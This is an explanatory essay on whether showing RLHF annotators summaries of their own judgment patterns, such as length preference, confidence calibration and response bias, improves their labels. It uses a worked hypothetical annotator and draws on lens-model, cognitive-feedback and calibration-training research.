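# Showing annotators their own judgment patterns and how it affects the quality of their labels

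## What annotators do and what can be shown to them

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called annotators, to judge the chatbots' answers, and then train their models on those judgments. Over several weeks, an annotator makes hundreds or thousands of judgments, enough to show patterns that can't be seen in any single one. One annotator scores everything low. Another tends to pick the longer answer, or feels certain far more often than the results justify. Software can find these patterns in seconds and show them to the annotator. It is less clear how seeing them affects the annotator's later labels. Most of what researchers know about this comes from psychology laboratories, language examinations, hiring and school grading, with little from AI itself.

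### How a judgment becomes training data

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent, but it reproduces offensive or useless text as readily as good text. The classic remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, annotators rank several of the model's outputs. Second, if several people judged the same output, the company combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Third, it trains another model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. Fourth, it adjusts the original model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the rankings directly.) The training procedure has no built-in way to distinguish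 a consistent habit in how annotators label from a quality that makes answers good.

Annotators' judgment patterns are usually drawn from preference labels, which record which of two outputs an annotator judged better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, stress that such a label records a comparison made under particular conditions and does not measure quality directly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, since it only has to be judged better than the alternative shown.

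Annotators may also rate answers one at a time, say from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"), or mark how much better one answer is than the other. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale of the second kind, with no option for a tie, but kept only which answer was preferred, not by how much. The same person can contradict themselves across formats. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), rating two answers separately sometimes gave a different result from comparing them directly. People explained their ratings by saying what was good about the answer, but explained their comparisons by naming differences, such as one answer sounding "a bit unnatural". A summary of someone's ratings may therefore describe their comparisons badly.

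Companies usually buy labels through specialist vendors. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about half a million dollars, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks calibrating the work, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Those first weeks would be a natural time to show annotators their own judgment patterns.

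Human labels now compete with labels from AI models, which cost far less. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human preference label at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic one, including the conversation it refers to, at one to two cents. They trained three small open models on each kind of data with equal budgets, and the synthetic data did as well or better at every budget up to $1,000. On general helpfulness, human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models once the human budget reached $13,000, but it never did so on summarization. The judge in these tests was an AI model, but it agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

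Yet human feedback remains central to this stage of training, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications or constitutions. Anthropic says in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the technical report that accompanies a release) that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert reports that leading laboratories regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and offers the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but are biased. If that is right, much of the value of human labels comes from different people erring in different directions, and feedback that pushed all annotators the same way could reduce that value.

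### A report card from 200 labels

Take an invented annotator, Ines. She has worked through 200 pairs of answers. For each pair she scored both answers from 1 to 5, chose the better one, and stated how sure she was of the choice, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. For 40 of the pairs, which she could not tell from the rest, experts had already settled which answer was better. Thirty colleagues judged the same 200 pairs. Her report card looks like this:

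| | Ines | Typical colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Average score given | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Chose the longer answer | 136 of 200 (68%) | 58% |
| Average confidence, 40 check pairs | 85% | 78% |
| Correct, 40 check pairs | 26 of 40 (65%) | 70% |

Showing Ines her own column gives her pattern feedback, which summarizes her tendencies across many labels. Adding her colleagues' column makes the card normative feedback, because she can see that she is stricter than most and more drawn to length. Item-level feedback would show her a single disagreement, for example that on pair 57 she chose the second answer while the experts chose the first, since the second recommended bleach for a wool jumper. She would learn about bleach and wool but not about her taste for long answers, and she could receive dozens of such corrections without noticing that they have length in common.

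Pattern feedback has the opposite weakness. The 68% does not identify any wrong label, and it may not reflect a fault, since longer answers are sometimes longer because they are more complete. Checking this requires the 40 check pairs that experts also judged. Suppose the experts preferred the longer answer in 22 of them and Ines in 28. Of her 14 mistakes, ten favored a longer answer that the experts had rejected and four a shorter one. Her lean toward longer answers now looks like an error. The average score and the length figure can be computed without paying experts, but without expert judgments they cannot show whether she should change.

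There are also few check pairs. She got 26 of 40 right, so her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The accuracy figure is therefore the least certain on the card, though it would matter most to her employer.

Human reviewers already give a rougher version of this feedback. According to *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025), a reviewer who checks one annotator's work separately soon forms a view of its quality and can then advise the annotator on the work as a whole, although reviewers have their own biases.

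### Three measures of a good label

Whether the card helps Ines depends on what counts as a better label. Accuracy is the share of her labels that match a trusted answer, such as the experts'. Consistency is how often she gives the same label when she sees the same item again. Agreement is how often her labels match those of other annotators, usually corrected for matches expected by chance. According to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), these correspond to what the content-analysis scholar Klaus Krippendorff called accuracy, stability and reproducibility.

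A project can measure all three and get different results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two AI answers were in form, in meaning and overall. On trick items, where the two answers were identical, they gave the expected top score 46 times out of 48. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.61 for form and only 0.33 for meaning. Yet when they rescored pairs after a delay, they repeated their exact score 19 times out of 24 for meaning and 18 out of 24 for form. These samples are small, but the results are consistent with annotators holding stable views about meaning that differ from one another's.

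Checking whether annotators give the same answer to repeated items can miss a consistent bias. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless annotator as someone who judges some pairs properly and picks at random on the rest. Repeated items expose that person well, because random answers often change. They would never expose someone who always picks the longer answer, because that person would be perfectly consistent. Banerjee and colleagues make the same point about machines. Their AI labeller's votes matched its own majority verdict about nine times out of ten, but they do not take this as a sign that it reflects what people prefer.

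Many preference labels can't be checked for accuracy because there is no trusted answer to compare them with. Two people can legitimately want different things from a chatbot. Coyne argues that the right check depends on why the company asked annotators. If they are applying the company's standards to new cases, their labels should be checked against the company's own answers. If they are judging a matter of fact, agreement among them is some evidence that they are right. But if they represent a public that is itself divided, the company shouldn't aim for high agreement, which could mean that it hired too narrow a group.

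When researchers report anything about the quality of their labels, they usually report how often annotators agree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites agreement rates for early models of 76% among OpenAI's annotators and 63% among Anthropic's. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task and agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summarization. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree about half the time, so 60% is not much better than chance. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major RLHF papers give no agreement figures when describing their methods.

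Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. In a small example, three annotators judge the same ten pairs of answers, and each makes two mistakes, all on different pairs. Each annotator is 80% accurate, any two of them agree on six of the ten pairs, and the majority vote is right on all ten because each mistake is outvoted. All three then see a chart showing that the team leans towards longer answers, and they decide to follow the team by always choosing the longer one. If the longer answer is better in seven of the ten pairs, agreement rises from 60% to 100%, and so does consistency, but each annotator's accuracy drops to 70%. The majority vote's accuracy also drops to 70%, because all three now make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise a similar concern about shared stress at work, which they suggest could bias everyone's labels in one direction. Their hypothesis is still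 to be tested, but averaging labels does not remove a bias that all the annotators share.

Real projects seldom have the data to rule this out. The annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) discussed their labels with colleagues and the project lead. They agreed with each other more than crowd workers who had labelled a similar amount of data without feedback, but it is unknown whether their labels were better.

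### What the card could do to later labels

Ines might improve by looking harder at pairs where one answer is much longer and catching some of the ten cases in which length misled her.

She might also distort her labels. On the check pairs, she chose the longer answer 28 times, and 18 of those choices were right. The experts chose it 22 times. If she switched six of her 28 choices at random to match their total, she would on average fix about two mistakes and make about four new ones. Her card would no longer show a lean towards length, but she would have roughly 24 correct labels instead of 26.

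Homogenization, in which annotators' labels become more alike, can come with either outcome. Labels converge and improve if everyone moves towards the experts, while moving towards the colleagues' column makes them converge on whatever the colleagues do. The last possibility is that nothing changes. Ines may ignore the card, or she may accept all of it and still not know what to do differently on the next pair.

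Telling these outcomes apart takes a comparison group, because annotators change even when nobody shows them a summary of their habits. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people mark persuasion techniques in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again, without seeing any such summary. They kept only about 65% of their technique labels in the second round, while their certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. The researchers had no trusted answers to compare against, so they could not directly tell whether the new labels were better. AI models did slightly better with the later labels as examples, but they were scored against the same group's labels from the middle of the project, so habits the annotators had settled into by then could explain some of the improvement.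 If the annotators had seen a summary between the rounds, researchers without a control group would have attributed all of these changes to it.

It is uncertain how far findings from examiners, recruiters and laboratory volunteers apply to an annotator like Ines. Like them, she judges a long run of items, by rating or choosing, and can easily lean on surface features such as length. There is no obvious reason for overconfidence to disappear when the item is a chatbot's answer instead of an essay. But psychologists often pick tasks with a known answer so that they can score people, and preference labels often lack one. Pay may matter too. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), outside annotators earned money per conversation, which gave them a reason to hurry, while in-house annotators earned an hourly wage and had more reason to take care.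 An annotator on piece rates earns nothing while reading a report card. Some patterns that cause problems in examining also have little effect on preference labels. An examiner who marks every essay a point too low can fail a candidate who deserved to pass, but an annotator who marks both answers a point too low still picks the same winner.

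## Showing people how they weigh the evidence

The report card showed that Ines chose the longer answer in 68% of pairs, which describes part of how she weighs evidence. Psychologists have been giving people descriptions like this for about half a century, mostly in tasks with a known right answer so they could check whether the descriptions helped. Much of this research uses the lens model, which distinguishes judges who have the wrong priorities from those who apply good priorities inconsistently.

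### Brunswik's lens model

A doctor has to infer the severity of an illness from symptoms and test results, which psychologists call cues. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) compares cues to a lens through which a person views what they want to judge. Each cue has some relation to the true answer on one side of the lens and some influence on the person's judgment on the other. Egon Brunswik built the model to study visual perception, borrowing the lens analogy from his colleague Fritz Heider. Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment in 1955.

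Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. He compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell why the estimates weren't more accurate. Inkblot responses may reveal little about intelligence, the clinicians may have relied on the wrong features, or they may have treated similar records differently on different days.

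To tell these apart, researchers run a regression, which finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce a person's judgments. Those weights are the person's policy. (Nobody supposes that the person does this sum in their head.) A second regression finds the weights that best predict the true answers:

judgment = s₁·cue₁ + s₂·cue₂ + … + remainder

true answer = e₁·cue₁ + e₂·cue₂ + … + remainder

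The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, connects the two. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it in this form:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r, or achievement, is the correlation between the person's judgments and the true answers. This is the model's measure of accuracy.
- Re is the predictability of the task: the correlation between the true answers and the best weighted sum of the cues.
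- Rs is the person's consistency: the correlation between their judgments and the judgments their own fitted policy would give. It reaches 1 if they apply the same weights every time.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the person's weights resemble the right ones.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It rises above zero when the person picks up something real that the regressions miss, such as a cue the researcher left out.

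The two square roots measure how much of the true answers and of the judgments the regressions leave unexplained.

Suppose that C is 0, so the second half of the equation drops out, and that Re is 0.8. A judge with nearly the right weights (G = 0.9) but mediocre consistency (Rs = 0.7) has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. Increasing consistency to 0.9 raises accuracy to 0.65. If the judge's weights are poor (G = 0.5), the same improvement in consistency raises accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.36, and even perfect consistency would bring it to just 0.40. That judge would gain more from correcting the weights, since increasing G to 0.9 with consistency still at 0.7 would raise accuracy to 0.50. If G is negative because the judge rewards what should count against an item, greater consistency makes the judgments worse.

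Karelaia and Hogarth collected these numbers from 78 papers covering 259 task settings. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249.) Average accuracy was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and task predictability at 0.79. If the judges had applied their existing policies with perfect consistency, average accuracy would have been about 0.64. After allowing for differences between tasks, experts were more consistent than novices, but their weights were no closer to the right ones. An experienced annotator's consistency is therefore weak evidence of a good policy.

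### Three kinds of information to show a judge

Cognitive feedback is feedback on how a person makes judgments, rather than on whether one answer was right. In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided it into three components, each corresponding to a different part of the lens model.

| Component | Subject | Lens model terms | Example for Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task information | How the cues relate to the right answer | Right weights, Re | Experts chose the longer answer in 22 of 40 check pairs |
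| Cognitive information | How the judge uses the cues | Judge's own weights, Rs | She chose the longer answer in 136 of 200 pairs |
| Functional validity information | How the judgments relate to the right answers | r, G, C | She was right on 26 of 40 check pairs |

Pattern feedback is cognitive information, the only one of the three kinds that doesn't need right answers. Her colleagues' 58% describes how other people judge, so it isn't task information unless the right answer is whatever her colleagues would choose. Karelaia and Hogarth left out experiments that treated other people's judgments as the right answer.

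### What the experiments found

The 1989 review suggested that task information was responsible for the improvements in earlier experiments. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) tested this in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. They had 133 students predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later, the students made the predictions again after being given task information, cognitive information, both, both plus functional validity information, or no feedback.

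All three groups that received task information did better than the group without feedback, but the group that saw only how it had used the cues did not. Adding cognitive information or functional validity information to task information brought no further gain. The students' reports of how understandable and helpful the feedback was did not differ between groups, so a company could not have identified the ineffective version by asking them.

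With about 27 students per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues repeated it with 323 students in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (1994), and again found that performance improved only with task information. They also varied how elaborate the feedback was and whether students saw it as graphs or as text and numbers. Neither made much difference, which suggests that a better-designed chart would not make up for leaving the right weights out of a report card. But both experiments used the same baseball task, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of judgment than their combined size suggests.

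Karelaia and Hogarth's collection covers a wider range of tasks. They compared people's accuracy in the first and last blocks of experiments that gave them a chance to learn:

| Feedback | Average r at the start | Average gain in r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Item-level ("outcome feedback") | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive information | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The raw gains are hard to compare because people who start lower have more room to improve and the tasks differed in other ways. After adjusting for these differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information added about 0.1 to the product of matching and consistency, the part of accuracy that depends on the judge. They found no such benefit from cognitive information or item-level feedback. But even task information had no reliable effect on r, so the evidence for task information is weaker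 here than in the baseball experiments. People also improved considerably without any feedback.

The main evidence in favor of cognitive information comes from *To thy own self be true* (Youmans and Stone, 2005). Participants judged the incomes of people who had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, then received feedback and judged the same incomes again. Some scenarios were designed to produce the dilution effect, in which useless details weaken the influence of useful ones. Cognitive information did little by itself, as in the baseball experiments. But people who received it together with task information improved more than those in any other condition, including task information alone.

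Youmans and Stone did not rely on correlation alone. They analyzed mean squared error, the average squared gap between judgment and truth, which also depends on whether the judgments are too high or too low overall and on how widely they spread:

error = (difference between the averages)² + (spread of judgments)² + (spread of true values)² − 2·r·(spread of judgments)·(spread of true values)

Suppose true incomes have a spread (standard deviation) of $20,000, a judge's estimates have the same spread and the right average, and r is 0.5. With incomes measured in thousands of dollars, the error is 400 + 400 − 400 = 400. If the judge halves the spread of the estimates but ranks everyone as before, the error falls to 100 + 400 − 200 = 300. Much of the benefit of task information came from this kind of change. People's estimates became less spread out, and they applied their policies more consistently.

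The spread of someone's judgments matters less for preference labels, because an annotator who must choose between two answers has no scale on which to be too extreme. The part of the benefit in the income task that came from less extreme judgments might therefore not appear, but annotators could still become more consistent.

It is unclear why adding cognitive information helped with incomes and not with baseball. The choice of measure is unlikely to explain it, since Balzer's team measured both the accuracy of the students' predictions and the correlation. People may have strong ideas about who earns what, and seeing their weights next to the right ones may show them which ideas to drop. That is a guess, and baseball fans have strong ideas too. Across the experiments, though, cognitive information on its own achieved little.

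### A cue that should not count

The experiment in *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback* (Durbin, 1991) comes closer to Ines's situation. Sixty people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California tried to reproduce a committee's ratings of job applicants, from 1 to 9, using three scores: relevant experience, a test of general ability and an interviewer's rating. They practiced on 70 applicants for whom all three scores counted equally, then rated three blocks of 26. In each block the committee ignored one score, which changed from block to block, and weighted the other two equally.

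Half of the participants could ask to see bars showing how much weight they and the committee had put on each score, along with the ratings they would have given if they had followed their own policy exactly. The other half could see only the committee's ratings. The group with the bars rated more accurately and consistently, and their policies matched the committee's more closely. People can evidently learn to stop using an irrelevant cue, and can do it again when a different cue becomes irrelevant.

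But the committee's bar almost revealed the answer. A participant who read it correctly could ignore one score and average the other two without looking at their own bar. Because the group had both bars, the experiment can't show whether participants benefited from seeing their own weights.

The comparison group was also easy to outperform. When cues are imperfect, even a good policy sometimes gives a wrong answer. Durbin explains that people who learn of a miss often abandon the policy behind it, even if it was correct, and may start guessing after repeated misses. Krotow (1992), in *The Impact of Cognitive Feedback on the Performance of Intelligence Analysts*, likewise found that naval intelligence analysts were more accurate with cognitive feedback than with outcome feedback. Adelman, in *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, found the same advantage when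 a task's content gave no hint of the right weights, even if the cues predicted the answer perfectly. All three experiments favor cognitive feedback over a list of right answers, but they are much weaker evidence for showing people only their own patterns.

Durbin's bars illustrate another problem, how to display a policy graphically. The software squared each weight before converting it to a share of the total, so weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 appeared as roughly 20%, 75% and 5%. Without the squaring, they would have been 29%, 57% and 14%. Someone who should be ignoring the last cue might well see 5% and feel no need to change.

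### What has to be true for the 68% to help

The case for telling Ines that she favors long answers can be written as a short argument:

1. The 68% describes how she decides.
2. Her weight on length is wrong, and she knows roughly what it should be.
3. She can change it without upsetting the rest of her judgment.
4. Therefore her later labels will be more accurate.

The 68% measures how often the annotator chose the longer answer, not how much length influenced her choices. If the more complete answer was also the longer one in 68% of the pairs, an annotator who cared only about completeness would get the same figure, and telling her to stop favoring length would be asking her to correct a bias she does not have. A regression that includes both cues can separate their effects, but its estimates become unreliable when the two nearly always occur together.

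Even if a regression confirms that Ines rewards length, she still needs to know how much weight it should get. Suppose she rates single answers on only two cues, correctness and length, which are unrelated. With cues and ratings in standard units, she puts a weight of 0.6 on correctness and 0.45 on length, and the rest of her rating is chance. Experts might ignore length and put 0.8 on correctness. Or they might give length some credit, because extra detail often helps, and put 0.7 on correctness and 0.4 on length. Her card would look the same in both cases. The table shows how her ratings would correlate with the experts' if she changed only her weight on length.

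| Ines's weight on length | Experts ignore length | Experts give length some credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (now) | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| −0.45 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Ignoring length helps her if the experts ignore it too, but makes her considerably worse if they give it some credit. Knowing the direction of her error isn't enough either. If she turns against long answers as strongly as she used to favor them, she ends up back at 0.48 in the first case and at 0.24 in the second. This would explain why cognitive information did so little by itself, since it gives people a reason to change without showing them how much.

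Forty check pairs are a small sample for estimating the right weight. The experts chose the longer answer in 22 of them, or 55%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 69%. Even if Ines had no lean either way, her mistakes would split at least as unevenly as ten to four about 18% of the time. With 80 check pairs and the same proportions, that would fall to about 4%. Estimating separate weights for length, correctness and tone would take still more expert labels, which cost more than ordinary ones.

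Written guidelines are an easier way to provide task information. If the company has told annotators that length earns no credit in itself, Ines already has some of that information, and the 68% figure may supply the part she lacks. Pattern feedback is most likely to help here, because this combination resembles the one that worked best in Youmans and Stone's study. It still differs from what most laboratory judges had, because a rule like this covers one cue and gives no weights for the others. Where annotators represent a public that disagrees, there may be no correct weight for length.

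An annotator who knows the right weight still has to be able to apply it. Durbin's participants did this when the cues were three numbers on a screen, but Ines has to work out for herself how accurate, complete, polite and readable each answer is. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. But people who had to work out the cues for themselves gained more from practice than people who were given them (0.38 against 0.16 in r), although they started much lower. So Ines could still learn despite the complexity of her task, but adjusting one weight cleanly doesn't look easy.

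The card may have side effects too, since Ines learns from it that someone is watching how she judges. Tetlock and Boettger found that people who had to account for their predictions used more of the information in front of them, both useful and useless, and became no better at telling the two apart. An annotator who feels watched might study both answers harder and still give weight to padding. The feedback "You favor long answers" also draws Ines's attention to herself, and a large review, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), suggests that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and toward the self.

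A more useful card would direct Ines's attention to the answers. Suppose a reviewer rereads the ten long answers that misled her and finds that seven open by restating the question at length. The reviewer could show her two or three of these next to the 68% figure and explain that the experts gave no credit for the restatement. Ines would then know to check for restatement in the next pair, and she would have no reason to mark down a long answer that needs its length.

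## Showing people their confidence and response biases

Another line on Ines's card compares her confidence with her results. On the 40 check pairs, she was 85% sure on average and right 65% of the time. The card couldn't show her how much weight length deserves, but it does give her a target for confidence, since her average confidence should match the share of pairs she gets right. Psychologists have shown people figures like these since the 1950s, and people's confidence often changes in response, though their choices between answers may not.

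### What a confidence score is made of

The Brier score grades stated probabilities. For each pair, subtract the outcome (1 if Ines was right, 0 if she was wrong) from her stated confidence and square the result. The average over all pairs is her score, and lower is better. Suppose her 40 check pairs break down like this:

| Stated confidence | Pairs | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
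| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Her Brier score is 0.255. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe how such a score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − discrimination + variability

- Calibration is the squared gap between stated confidence and the share correct, averaged over the levels. Ines is 20 points too confident at every level, so hers is 0.2² = 0.04. Zero is perfect.
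- Discrimination is the squared gap between the share correct at each level and her overall 65%, averaged in the same way. Hers is 0.0125. Higher is better, because it means that the pairs she feels sure about really do differ from the rest.
- Variability depends only on the overall share correct: 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

An annotator who made the same choices but rated her confidence at 50% every time would score 0.25, slightly better than Ines. If Ines took 20 points off every rating, her calibration term would drop to zero and her score to 0.215. But she would still have 26 correct labels out of 40, so a company that trains only on her choices would gain nothing. The correction would matter more to a company that sends every pair below 70% confidence to a second annotator.

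Ines could also reach perfect calibration by answering "65%" for every pair, which would make her confidence ratings useless for finding her mistakes. Stone and Opel cite the example of a doctor who puts the chance of a boy at 50% before every birth. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the estimate doesn't help parents predict their baby's sex.

Discrimination in the table above means how well she knows when she is right. Telling better answers from worse ones is a separate ability, which the company could measure by asking her how likely it is that the *first* answer is better. Someone who is 75% sure of every choice and right three times out of four shows no discrimination on the first measure and a fair amount on the second. Stone and Opel used the second measure in their experiment.

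### Response bias and sensitivity

Signal detection theory makes a similar separation for yes-or-no labels. Suppose Ines also checks 200 answers for harmful content, and 100 of them are harmful. She flags 60 of the harmful answers (hits) and 10 of the harmless ones (false alarms). The 40 harmful answers she lets through are misses. The theory assumes that each answer gives her a stronger or weaker impression of harm, and that she flags it when the impression passes some threshold. Two numbers then describe her:

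d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between Ines's typical impressions of harmful and harmless answers. Response bias, c, is how far her threshold lies from the midpoint between those impressions. Her d′ is 1.53 and her c is 0.51. A positive c means she leans towards "no".

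A summary can show this bias with two totals, the 70 answers she flagged and the 100 answers that were harmful. She can correct it just by lowering her threshold. If she moved the threshold to the midpoint, she would flag 30 more answers, about 18 of them harmful, and her accuracy would rise from 75% to 78%. That assumes she can find the answers she nearly flagged. If she picked 30 more at random, only about nine would be harmful and her accuracy would fall to 69%.

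Neither response raises d′, which depends on what she notices in an answer. If she misses harmful medical advice because she doesn't know the safe dose of a drug, she won't learn it from a count of her past flags. She would need task information, such as a rule or worked examples.

In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) found the same division in two experiments with 518 people. About half received feedback on a perceptual task and the rest received none. Feedback reduced response bias and improved calibration, but sensitivity stayed the same even after seven days of training. The experiments gave feedback on each trial and did not test summaries. But people who learn the result of every trial could work out the totals and also learn from the individual items, so it would be surprising if totals alone improved sensitivity when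 trial-by-trial feedback did not.

### Training people to state the right confidence

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the classic experiments. In the first, people answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and stated their confidence in each answer. After each session they saw their scores and a graph of their calibration, and discussed them with a trainer for five to ten minutes. They improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training, so an annotation company would be coaching some people who don't need it.

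The trainers did not tell participants which answers were right, so this feedback was more purely about judgment patterns than most. It worked, while feedback on cue weights mostly did not, probably because participants could see from it how to correct themselves. Someone who learns that they are right 75% of the time when they say 90% knows roughly what to say next time.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, then gave three groups 500 two-choice questions of the same kind, such as which of two cities has more people. The first group was fifteen people who had gone through the training three to twelve months earlier, and the second was twelve people who had not. The third was eight psychologists and research assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Some of the trained people had already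 answered these questions during their training, but nobody had told them the right answers.

| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Confidence minus share correct | +6 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Calibration term (0 is perfect) | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Response to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

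All eight researchers were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the researchers had overcorrected after reading so often that people are overconfident, though nobody had measured them before they took up the subject. As a group, they were no better calibrated than people who had never heard of the problem. Normative feedback and general briefings may lead annotators to overcorrect in the same way, since an annotator who hears that "most annotators are overconfident" doesn't learn whether she is.

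The trained group did best on calibration, but perhaps partly by luck. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because they adjust their confidence too little for difficulty. The last row of the table measures this adjustment by dividing the rise in average confidence from the hard half of the test to the easy half by the rise in accuracy. Training lowered people's general level of confidence without improving this adjustment. The lower level suited questions that they got right about two-thirds of the time, and this test happened to be about that hard. On an easier test, the same people would probably have looked underconfident.

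Stone and Opel tested confidence feedback against teaching in a single experiment. Eighty-four students with no background in art history saw 100 slides of artworks and stated the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then received performance feedback, meaning a graph of their own calibration and two to five minutes of individual advice. Another received environmental feedback, a 30-minute lecture on how to recognize each period, which amounts to task information. The third group received neither. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. On the harder half of the slides, the groups changed as follows:

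| | Own calibration | Lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Correct | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |

Performance feedback made people less overconfident but did not help them date the art. The lecture helped them date it but did not reduce their overconfidence, and on the easier slides it raised their overconfidence from 4 points to 11, as they overestimated how much they had learned. On those same slides, the group that saw its own calibration went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

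The benefit of performance feedback is less certain than the table suggests. Compared with the group that received nothing, the drop in overconfidence was barely statistically significant on hard slides and not significant on easy ones. The trainer had also told people to avoid extreme answers where appropriate, and most of the drop came from people no longer answering 0% or 100%, so the advice alone might have caused much of it.

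Showing annotators their discrimination scores may not improve their discrimination. Stone and Opel describe a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people predicted football games. Those who saw their calibration became better calibrated, but those who saw their discrimination scores did not improve on any measure.

### Cheaper feedback and harder tests

Personal coaching is expensive, and newer experiments with cheaper or more standardized feedback have had mixed results. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports the largest, with 610 people in one experiment and 871 in the other. Participants chose the more populous of two cities and stated their confidence. People in one group saw after every question whether they were right and how many points their confidence had earned, and after each block of questions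 how over- or underconfident they had been overall. Their calibration did not improve. This feedback is closer to an automated report card than anything in the 1980 experiments, and the samples are many times larger, so the result should count heavily against expecting much from an extra line on Ines's card.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice did find some benefit from training in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, which they describe as exploratory. They had 153 business students forecast American football games over 11 weeks, and less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence. The training may have helped because the app offered a course of practice, not just a summary.

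Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, raise a more basic doubt about what successful training teaches. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a three-to-four-hour commercial course with repeated tests and feedback on their results. Before and after the course, they did two tasks about city populations. In the first, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. In the second, they judged statements true or false and rated their confidence.

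The analysts' ranges were far too narrow before the course and improved afterwards. But they were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and they became more so. If the course had taught them to monitor their own knowledge, their confidence should have fallen on the ranges and risen on the true-or-false questions. It fell on both, and the people who improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general. The study had no control group, but practice alone would not obviously make underconfident people even less confident.

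The course materials warned far more about overconfidence than about underconfidence, so a more balanced course might do better. Another problem is that Ines gets a single figure for all kinds of pairs. She may be overconfident on factual questions and underconfident on tone, and seeing "85% against 65%" would lead her to lower her confidence on both.

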